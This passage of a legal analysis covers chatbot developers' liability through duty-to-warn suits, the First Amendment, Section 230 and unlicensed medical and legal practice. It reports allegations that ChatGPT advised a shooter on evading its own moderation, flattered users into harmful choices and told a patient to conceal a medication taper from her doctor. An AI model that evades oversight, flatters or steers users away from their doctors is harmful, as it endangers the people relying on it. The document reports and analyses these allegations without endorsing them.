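An anonymous woman's suit against OpenAI comes closer to the facts of *Tarasoff*. She alleges that her ex-boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility, would return to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI says it suspended his account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation, and she sued the next day. Her lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge issued a temporary restraining order that kept the account blocked, and told OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17.

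The order was an emergency measure and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. But a duty of care is about as easy to recognize here as in any case, because the potential victim was a known person asking for help and OpenAI could block the account with almost no effort. If she had warned OpenAI months earlier, the company would also struggle to claim ignorance.

A mass shooting is a harder case because the attacker may never name a target. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

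OpenAI cannot so easily claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because before it banned the shooter's account in June 2025, its staff had read some of her conversations describing scenarios involving gun violence. British Columbia sued in September 2026, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to call the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. After the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter saying he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted law enforcement, but the apology is not an admission that the law required a warning.

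OpenAI has asked a federal court in California to dismiss these cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company denies having the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". If the user described violence without naming anyone, OpenAI has a strong argument, since even a therapist might not have been liable under California's statute. The companies and Altman also argue that the suits belong in another country's courts, so the judge may never decide whether California law imposes a duty to warn.

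The victims' families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, a claim that does not require a special relationship. They would have to show that the company knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures make deliberate help less plausible, but she also appears to have asked for forbidden material very often. A few damaging answers could still matter, and *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding the company's moderation systems.

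The two sides also disagree about an update in the fall of 2025. The plaintiffs claim it made violent content easier to get. OpenAI says she complained about the new version and planned to switch to another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. If that is right, the plaintiffs will find it harder to prove that ChatGPT was still contributing by February 2026.

Causation would be difficult to prove in any case. The plaintiffs would have to show that the police would have acted on a report in June 2025, and that their action would have prevented an attack eight months later. It might be easier to show that OpenAI was careless in letting her open a second account, because blocking a banned user does not require predicting a crime or reporting anyone.

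### Privacy and false alarms

A duty to report dangerous users would require OpenAI to read more private conversations, and some users already object to its reviews. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that the company misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside firms reviewed millions of chats. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it, including many who would never hurt anyone.

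Therapists raised the same objection to *Tarasoff*, and some evidence supports their concern. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5 percent, possibly because patients hid their violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. His estimate rests on only one comparison between states, and other differences between them might explain the result. Chatbot users may also behave differently from patients who have agreed to treatment.

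Privacy law is a weaker objection. OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Corley ruled that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Even if it does, it allows but does not require a provider to tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The act therefore did not prevent OpenAI from calling the police, and it does not give the victims a claim because OpenAI didn't call.

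False alarms are a more serious problem because attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning a serious attack, and that a detector catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the others. It would flag 40 attackers and about 5,000 harmless people. If the company reported everyone flagged, more than 99 percent of its reports would be wrong. Some of the people wrongly reported would be novelists, and others would be mentally ill people for whom a visit from armed police could be dangerous.

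Human reviewers could make the reports much more accurate. If they cleared 95 percent of the harmless users but also missed a quarter of the attackers, the company would report 30 attackers and 250 harmless people, or about one attacker in every nine reports. Many people would accept that ratio to prevent a massacre, although the company would fail to report ten attackers whom the software had flagged.

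The false-alarm objection is therefore strongest against a duty to report everything the software flags. It is weaker when trained staff have already read the messages and recommended calling the police, as British Columbia alleges OpenAI's staff did. But a company could avoid a duty limited to such cases by not employing anyone to read the messages. To prevent that, the law would also have to require a reasonable amount of review.

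## Do free speech or platform immunity protect what a chatbot says?

Even if a plaintiff proves that a company was careless and that its chatbot caused harm, the company may be protected by the First Amendment or Section 230. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to punish or suppress speech. Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. The two defenses are awkward to combine because a company seeking free speech protection does best to present the chatbot's replies as expression, preferably its own, but under Section 230 it has to show that they came from someone else.

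### Songs, films and games

The First Amendment restricts government censorship, but it can also apply to a private lawsuit because a court enforces the judgment. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded a city official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement with minor errors. The US Supreme Court held that such awards must satisfy the First Amendment, because fear of ruinous damages can silence people as effectively as a criminal law.

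Judges have since rejected many suits that blamed art or entertainment for a death. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free speech group, listed several in a brief supporting Character Technologies in *Garcia*. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a boy who had killed a neighbor claimed that television had addicted him to violence. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), the family of a Texas state trooper sued over a Tupac Shakur album that his killer had been playing. In *McCollum*, the Ozzy Osbourne case, the California court found the suicide unforeseeable and also held that the First Amendment barred the claim.

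The judges feared that artists would release only bland work if they were liable for how the most fragile person in a huge audience reacted. They also relied on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets the government punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause it imminently and is likely to succeed. A record made years earlier almost never meets that test.

But the California Supreme Court gave no such protection to the radio station in *Weirum*, whose live broadcast sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles. It held that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury merely because words caused it. A chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager is probably closer to that broadcast than to a record. The fear of blandness is still partly justified, because a developer could avoid liability by making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all.

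*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) helps the companies more. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, reasoning that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books do. Interactivity made no difference, since readers of choose-your-own-adventure stories also decide what happens next. California's evidence was also poor, because its studies showed only a correlation between games and aggression. A bereaved family suing over a chatbot is in a somewhat different position, because it has to prove that the chatbot harmed one particular person, and an award of damages would not ban the chatbot for everyone else.

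### The right to receive speech

The First Amendment also protects people who want to read or hear something. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans file a request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressees, not those of the foreign senders.

Character Technologies based its defense in *Garcia* on its users' right to receive messages. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) reports the company's argument that a victory for Megan Garcia would violate its users' right to interact with its characters, partly because she wanted a court order that would make the characters less engaging and less lifelike. Calvert notes that this argument lets a court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its makers are speaking. Goldman adds that it also leaves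 the company free to deny being the publisher if someone sues it for defamation. But he was uncomfortable about celebrating a right to receive messages when the recipient was allegedly addicted to them and used them to harm himself.

### What Judge Conway decided

Megan Garcia (2025) attached Conway's order to her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*. Conway first held that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. Litigants usually can't rely on other people's rights, but courts make exceptions for sellers. Conway compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21.

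The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and here Conway was unconvinced. In her view, the defendants had pointed out that chatbots resemble video games and social media without explaining how. She thought speech had to be expressive, meaning that it communicates an idea, and that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model inside a chatbot.)

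Conway found guidance in a solo opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett thought that an algorithm that removes posts supporting a particular position carries out a human decision to exclude that message. She was less sure about an AI tool that itself determines which posts are "hateful", because a human being might not have made any expressive choice. Conway considered Character.AI's output more like the product of such a tool, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

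Conway therefore postponed the question. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, goes further than she did. In its summary of the ruling, it states flatly that the outputs are not protected speech because they lack human intention. Conway could have decided later that they are protected, once she had evidence about how the company trained its model.

She never had to, because the case settled after the court refused Character Technologies permission to appeal immediately. A federal court can allow such an appeal if a debatable legal question controls the case and an early answer might shorten it. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, the law professor Daniel Lyons (2026) argues that many chatbot replies are protected speech and expects the question to return.

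### The critics of the ruling

FIRE objected that Conway had overlooked the people who shape a chatbot's replies. Developers choose the training material and reward some replies over others, while users steer the conversation with their messages. FIRE compared talking to the *Game of Thrones* character with talking to an actor dressed as her, which the First Amendment would almost certainly protect.

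Clay Calvert's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a more precise criticism. Barrett was asking whether companies make editorial choices when software sorts other people's posts. Calvert found it odd that Conway looked for a human editor after accepting that *Garcia* concerned users' rights. His objection is strong, especially because the Court in *Lamont* protected readers without asking about the sender's rights. Conway could answer that users' right to receive speech covers chatbot output only if that output is speech.

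Both FIRE and Goldman also cite *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which a federal judge in Illinois held that the First Amendment applied to claims about addictive game features. The plaintiffs had argued that the companies could fix those features without changing any content. The judge compared requiring such fixes to ordering novelists not to end chapters on cliffhangers. But he also relied on the games' human creators having "intended" the words and images that the algorithms produced. A chatbot's developer often can't predict what its model will write, let alone intend it.

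### Can there be speech without a speaker?

The law professor Peter Salib makes the fullest case against protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when ChatGPT answers a question, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating, because the model has no rights, the user did not write the answer, and the developer built a system that can produce almost any opinion, including many that nobody at the company holds or has considered. He compares developers to parents, whose views we can't infer from what their child says. He accepts that users may have some right to receive the output, but thinks this right is weaker than the protection for speech itself.

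Garcia's lawyers argued that predictive text is not speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). One of them, Matthew Bergman, called generative AI "purely a process of statistical correlation" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

FIRE replies that if a chatbot's output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone, yet courts are already hearing defamation suits over AI. In July 2026 Google failed to end one brought by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). FIRE's reply is clever but not decisive, because a court could hold a company liable for circulating a false statement that readers believe, even if no human meant to make it. A court would find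 it harder to justify treating the company as the speaker when someone sues it but not when it claims a right to speak.

The more serious objection is that governments could control what chatbots say. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Bloomberg Government that without constitutional protection, a government could forbid chatbots to acknowledge more than two genders. Few people who want OpenAI to compensate a grieving family would also want officials to decide which political answers ChatGPT may give. Users' right to receive information might prevent such control, but only if courts give that right more weight than Salib does.

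Salib's argument also works better for some replies than for others. If a developer trains its chatbot to respond to any mention of suicide with a particular message and a crisis line number, that message is the company's. So, more loosely, is OpenAI's written instruction to give distressed users space to feel heard. An unscripted sentence in the ninth hour of a conversation is a much better example of words that nobody intended.

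A company can strengthen its free speech defense by showing how carefully it shaped its chatbot's replies, but the same evidence would help a plaintiff prove that the company chose the dangerous behavior. In May 2026, OpenAI instead told a federal judge in Illinois that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs and cannot encourage conduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026). That position would make it hard for OpenAI to call the replies its own expression, though it can still argue that users have a right to read them.

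### Speech that still leads to liability

A court could accept that chatbots produce speech and still allow some claims over what they say. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out to Bloomberg Government that words can be speech and also be threats, incitement or sexual exploitation. Judges could ask whether a particular claim falls within an area where the law already allows liability for words.

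Professional advice is one such area. A patient can sue a doctor for recommending the wrong dose, even though the doctor only spoke. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, but accepted malpractice suits as a traditional way of regulating professional conduct. The schedule for reducing epilepsy medication would fit this reasoning well, because it was allegedly personal medical advice and expressed no view on public affairs. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT never had a professional relationship with the user. States also can't avoid the First Amendment by labeling a conversation as treatment. In *Otto v. City of Boca Raton* (2020), the appeals court that reviews Conway's rulings blocked local bans on talk therapy meant to change minors' sexual orientation.

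The First Amendment does not protect fraud. A chatbot character that claims to be a licensed therapist is making a false statement that a user may rely on. But fraud normally requires knowledge that the statement is false, so a plaintiff would have to show that people at the company knew what the characters were telling users. A fraud claim is easier to make over an advertisement that calls a chatbot safe, because employees wrote the advertisement.

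Words that form part of a crime can also lead to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers. The Massachusetts court that upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction also rejected her free speech defense.

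In 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled on the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, which can include giving instructions. If a California judge applied that distinction to the Raines' allegations, ChatGPT's discussion of methods would be easier to punish than its remark that Adam did not owe his parents his survival. The philosophical exchanges that Mathias Habib's family blames would have the most protection. Eugene Volokh, a free speech scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Bloomberg Government that *Romeo and Juliet* also romanticizes teenage suicide, and that juries should not decide whether it does so unreasonably.

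The First Amendment may also affect which kind of tort claim survives. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed states to hold publishers liable for negligently defaming private people, but prohibited liability without fault. If courts extended that rule to chatbots, plaintiffs could still sue over the content of a reply for negligence, but not under strict product liability, so it would matter much less whether ChatGPT is a product.

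Claims about missing safeguards still raise free speech problems, but fewer. Goldman argued in May 2025 that the First Amendment categorically prohibits mandatory age checks online, and that an app therefore cannot be defective for lacking them. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The decision rules out Goldman's categorical claim, although it does not cover ordinary chatbots. It would be most useful to plaintiffs who, like Garcia, allege that a chatbot had sexual conversations with a minor.

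### What Section 230 covers

Section 230 prohibits courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, the Massachusetts judges who considered Instagram's design divided the rule into three requirements: the defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else.

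ChatGPT probably meets the first requirement, and a complaint about a harmful reply may well meet the second. The third is much harder to meet, because the statute defines an information content provider to include anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Several parties can be responsible for the same text, so a company that helped create it can't avoid liability by showing that others did too.

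Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it does not cover chatbots, as the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Neither view binds a court, and whether Section 230 applies may depend on what the chatbot did.

### Three replies about a medicine

Suppose a health website wrongly states that patients can stop taking a certain drug overnight, and a chatbot quotes the sentence to a user and names the website. The developer has a good defense because the website provided the information. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google when an automated search excerpt placed a man's name next to a description of someone else's crime, because Google had added nothing to the text. A developer would lose that protection if its chatbot misquoted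 the page.

Suppose the chatbot summarizes three websites and tells the user that stopping overnight is safe. If one of the sites made that claim, the developer can argue that it only passed on someone else's error. Courts in the western United States usually ask whether a company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and they have held that Yelp does not create new content when it averages its users' ratings. But if all three sites warned against stopping suddenly and the summary left the warning out, the dangerous part came from the model. A judge might also treat any summary as the developer's own work. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was responsible, at least in part, for creating the dossiers on people that it offered for sale.

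Finally, suppose a user writes that she feels worthless and is sick of her antidepressants. Without consulting any websites, the chatbot replies that she knows her own body best and that stopping tonight would be a brave decision. No other person provided that sentence. The developer could argue that its model learned from other people's writing and was responding to the user's prompt, much as a search engine completes a half-typed query. But a journalist who learned everything she knows from books is still the author of her articles. The harm also comes from the flattery, which results partly from the reward signals the developer chose for training.

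The survivors of the Florida State University shooting will face a version of this dispute. OpenAI's spokesman said that ChatGPT had given the shooter factual answers that were widely available online, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan mass shooting*. That may help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT made little difference to the attack, but it does not establish that another person provided the answers. A victim's family argues in its complaint that ChatGPT reasons and analyzes and is not a passive store of other people's information, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

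Character.AI is slightly different because its users can design characters. If a user wrote a cruel description of a character, Section 230 might protect the company from a claim about that description, but it would offer much less protection from a claim about what the company's model then wrote in the character's voice.

### What companies have pleaded and courts have decided

Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment in *Garcia*. Bloomberg Government reported in October 2025 that no one had yet invoked Section 230 in the chatbot injury cases. The next month, according to press accounts, OpenAI listed it as a defense in its answer to the Raines' complaint. Defendants often list every defense they might want later, so this may not mean OpenAI expects to win on it.

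OpenAI also appears to be relying on free speech in the Florida State case. In October 2026, the widow of one of the victims told the court that the First Amendment did not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, suggested that the Tumbler Ridge suits could let courts settle the question. In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, Judge Schulman appears not to have ruled on either defense as of early December 2026.

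The closest Section 230 rulings concern advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a federal judge in California refused to apply Section 230 at an early stage because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads. In *Suddeth*, decided the same month, Meta kept its protection because the plaintiffs objected to how its algorithms had spread the content. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge later dismissed *Bouck* under federal securities law. But if Meta can lose its protection by helping to write someone else's ad, a developer whose model wrote an entire reply has a weaker claim to protection.

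Two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, one of the firms on the defense side in *Garcia*, find judges increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the motion-to-dismiss stage, according to the firm's summary of their article, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Quinn Emanuel, another of the defense firms, notes that claims about a platform's design have sometimes gone forward even where other people's content played a part. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), for example, parents could sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Judge Kuhl likewise ruled in 2023 that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the negligence claim against the social media companies.

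A company that succeeds with one defense may weaken the other. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after TikTok recommended her ten-year-old daughter a video of a dangerous challenge and the girl died attempting it. The Supreme Court had recently described platforms' curated feeds as their own expression. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore its own speech, which Section 230 did not cover.

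In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it Section 230 protection, because the statute is a defense to liability and not a right to avoid being sued (Techdirt, *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, 2026). Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services will have to fight long and expensive cases before they can win, which is a real financial burden for small websites that host other people's posts. The ruling also makes it more likely that OpenAI will have to hand over internal documents to families suing it in federal court in California before an appeals court considers Section 230.

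### Bills in Congress

Congress could resolve the Section 230 question by amending the statute. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would remove immunity for claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a formal vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. The bill is broader than it needs to be, because a website might become liable for a user's lie if the user polished a defamatory post with the site's AI editing tool. A bill limited to text that a company's own model composed would avoid that problem and still cover nearly all chatbot injury cases.

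Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government, it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue the developers. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Congress can narrow Section 230 but cannot override the First Amendment, so a developer sued under the AI LEAD Act could still raise the free speech defense that Conway left undecided.

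## When is chatbot advice unlicensed professional practice?

Doctors, therapists and lawyers also work largely in words, and the First Amendment does not normally stop clients from suing them over careless advice. Several plaintiffs now argue that ChatGPT did a licensed professional's work and that OpenAI should be liable for it as a professional would be.

### What a professional owes a client

A friend who suggests the wrong medicine usually isn't liable for the mistake, and under *Winter* neither is the publisher of a mushroom guide. A doctor, however, must practice with the skill of a competent doctor, keep the patient's information confidential, and put the patient's interests first. The law expects more of doctors because patients tell them private facts, can't easily judge their advice, and act on it anyway.

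A person who poses as a doctor is generally held to a doctor's standard. A Character.AI character allegedly told Sewell Setzer that it was a licensed therapist, which would be an easy case if a human had said it. ChatGPT seldom claims to hold a license, so plaintiffs suing OpenAI rely more on how closely it tailors its advice to the individual user.

Courts have treated tailored advice differently from general advice. In 1967, New York's highest court decided that Norman Dacey's bestseller *How to Avoid Probate!* was not unlicensed legal practice, because it gave every reader the same forms and instructions. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court found that the owner of a bankruptcy website had practiced law without a license. His software selected which legal exemptions each customer should claim, and he had advertised it as an expert system that knew the law. ChatGPT is much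 closer to that software than to Dacey's book, because it also tailors its answers to each user.

A professional can also owe a duty to someone who relies on their advice, even if neither of them agreed to it. In *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), a Minnesota lawyer told a woman at a first meeting that he didn't think she had a case. She believed him and let the deadline for suing pass. He was liable for malpractice even though she had never hired or paid him.

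Professional law could affect chatbots in two ways. If a court applied a professional's standard of care, OpenAI could keep answering medical questions but would have to pay damages for careless answers. Licensing law is harsher because it bans unlicensed practice however good the advice is, and a chatbot can't ordinarily get a license.

### Three suits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he uploaded scans and lab results to ChatGPT, which diagnosed a nervous system disorder and wrote him a recovery plan. It allegedly advised him to stay in his recliner and not to consider his dizzy spells serious until he had eight to ten more. On July 13, 2025, hours after ChatGPT allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous",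 blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

Winters combines licensing law with negligence. Under California's rules of evidence, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and so caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. Winters claims that OpenAI broke both the state's old ban on practicing medicine without a license and AB 489, a new law against AI systems that imply they are licensed health professionals. If the presumption applies, OpenAI would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

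OpenAI has a good answer in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a patient said an unlicensed chiropractor had paralyzed her. New York's highest court held that the missing license did not show carelessness, because a practitioner who treats patients skillfully does not harm them by lacking a certificate. New York later changed that rule by statute, and California judges need not follow it, but the reasoning is persuasive. Under it, Winters would have to show that the advice was bad, which his ordinary negligence claims require anyway. He also lives in Florida, and states usually regulate medicine according to where the patient is. His claim under AB 489 looks even weaker because that law took effect almost six months after his embolism.

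The parents of Sam Nelson, the 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, face the same timing problem. Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued on May 12, 2026, but their son died on May 31, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine by recommending particular drugs and doses. Their most damaging evidence, described in PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), is a conversation from the day he died. ChatGPT allegedly warned him that one way of mixing sedatives could stop people breathing, then suggested a sedative to treat nausea caused by another drug.

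Much of what Nelson asked about was recreational drug use, which no doctor would have helped him with, but choosing a drug and a dose to relieve a symptom is very close to prescribing. His parents want damages and an order pausing ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI launched in January 2026, until independent experts certify it as safe. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT no longer available (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). That may be a reason not to order changes to the current product, but it doesn't excuse the company for the old version's advice.

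The lawsuit by Bowen Wan's parents avoids the timing problem. Wan, who had epilepsy, was 31 and had just learned that Amazon was eliminating her job. She worried that her medication was affecting her speech in interviews. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT planned a taper beginning on January 16, 2026, two weeks after AB 489 took effect. Wan died around February 12, and the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents allege that the taper contributed to it. They sued on October 27 and, according to Law360, claim that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license.

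The schedule may not be the parents' best evidence, because OpenAI could argue that its pace was within the limits on the drug's official label. It allegedly reduced her dose to zero over about 25 days, and the label calls for at least two weeks. The parents answer that a doctor would first have asked whether she should stop at all, and what would control her seizures if she did. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor about the taper and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug, neither of which a competent professional would be likely to do.

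AB 489 may still not help them much, because it concerns implied credentials, and a taper schedule doesn't by itself imply that a licensed human wrote it. The older ban on unlicensed practice fits better. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the licensing claims in any of the three suits.

Other plaintiffs are extending the theory to emotional support. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a negligence claim based on California's business code. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a man's claim that ChatGPT broke state law by advising him on mental health treatment. These claims will be harder to win if the chatbot only listened and comforted, since friends and clergy can lawfully do that without a license.

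### An insurer sues over legal advice

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, over another person's use of ChatGPT. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) summarizes the insurer's allegations about what she did next. The insurer alleges that she uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and that ChatGPT agreed he had. It also alleges that she fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, one of which contained an invented citation.

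If that is accurate, the chatbot's sycophancy led to legal costs. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practicing law without a license. Kalish thinks a friend who had done the same work would plainly have broken the licensing law, because people may represent themselves but an unlicensed friend may not represent them.

OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice" but can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. Kalish accuses the company of wanting it both ways, but the two positions are not really inconsistent, since a calculator is useful without intending anything. Lack of intent is a better defense against the claims of interference and abuse of process than against the licensing claim, which concerns what OpenAI supplied.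 Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and can have intentions. It also cites OpenAI's description of AI agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on their goal, but this is weak evidence of what anyone intended when a consumer chatbot drafted motions for Dela Torre.

Nippon's case has two other difficulties. The insurer relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services. Courts have also usually justified these laws as protection for clients, and Nippon was the client's opponent. The Illinois Supreme Court said in 1841 that the rule guarded a litigant against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". The motion to dismiss was still pending on October 9, 2026.

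### Four state laws

Legislatures in four states have written rules for health chatbots instead of waiting for courts to stretch the old ones.

| Law | What it forbids or requires | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (August 2025) | Forbids offering or advertising therapy, including by AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for support tasks, but not to conduct therapy or make treatment decisions on its own | Any person or company offering therapy to the public in Illinois, and licensed therapists | Up to $10,000 per violation |
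| Nevada, AB 406 (July 2025) | Forbids supplying AI specifically programmed to do a mental health professional's work, or claiming that an AI can provide such care | AI providers, with separate limits for schools and licensed professionals | Up to $15,000 per violation for AI providers |
| Utah, HB 452 (May 2025) | Allows AI therapy, but requires the chatbot to disclose that it is not human, restricts advertising, and bans most sale or sharing of users' messages and health data | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Up to $2,500 per violation, and up to $5,000 for defying an order |
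| California, AB 489 (January 2026) | Forbids terms or phrases, in an AI's advertising or its replies, that imply a licensed person is providing the care | Developers and deployers | Existing penalties and court orders sought by the health licensing boards, with each use a separate violation |

The laws in Nevada and Utah mainly affect companies that build or present a product as a therapist. Nevada's main ban probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, which isn't "specifically programmed" for therapy, although far more people confide in ChatGPT than in any therapy app. The Illinois law could apply more broadly because it defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, which could describe many conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. But it exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, and OpenAI would no doubt say that it doesn't present ChatGPT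 that way.

A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by removing the word "therapist" from its website without making its chatbot any safer. AB 489 is somewhat better in this respect because it also covers the chatbot's replies. If a character introduces itself as a psychologist, that could violate the law even if the developer's advertising makes no such claim. But AB 489 does not address bad advice from a chatbot that identifies itself as software.

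None of the four laws expressly gives an injured user the right to sue, so Winters tries to use AB 489 as a standard of care in a negligence claim. Separate laws on companion chatbots impose other duties, such as having a protocol for users who mention suicide.

### When is software a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Federal law defines a device partly by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA judges intended use from a company's labels and advertising, but it can also consider the product's design and how the company sells it. A language model sold as an app to treat depression is a device, but the same model sold to write emails, plan holidays and answer questions generally isn't, even if many of the questions are about depression.

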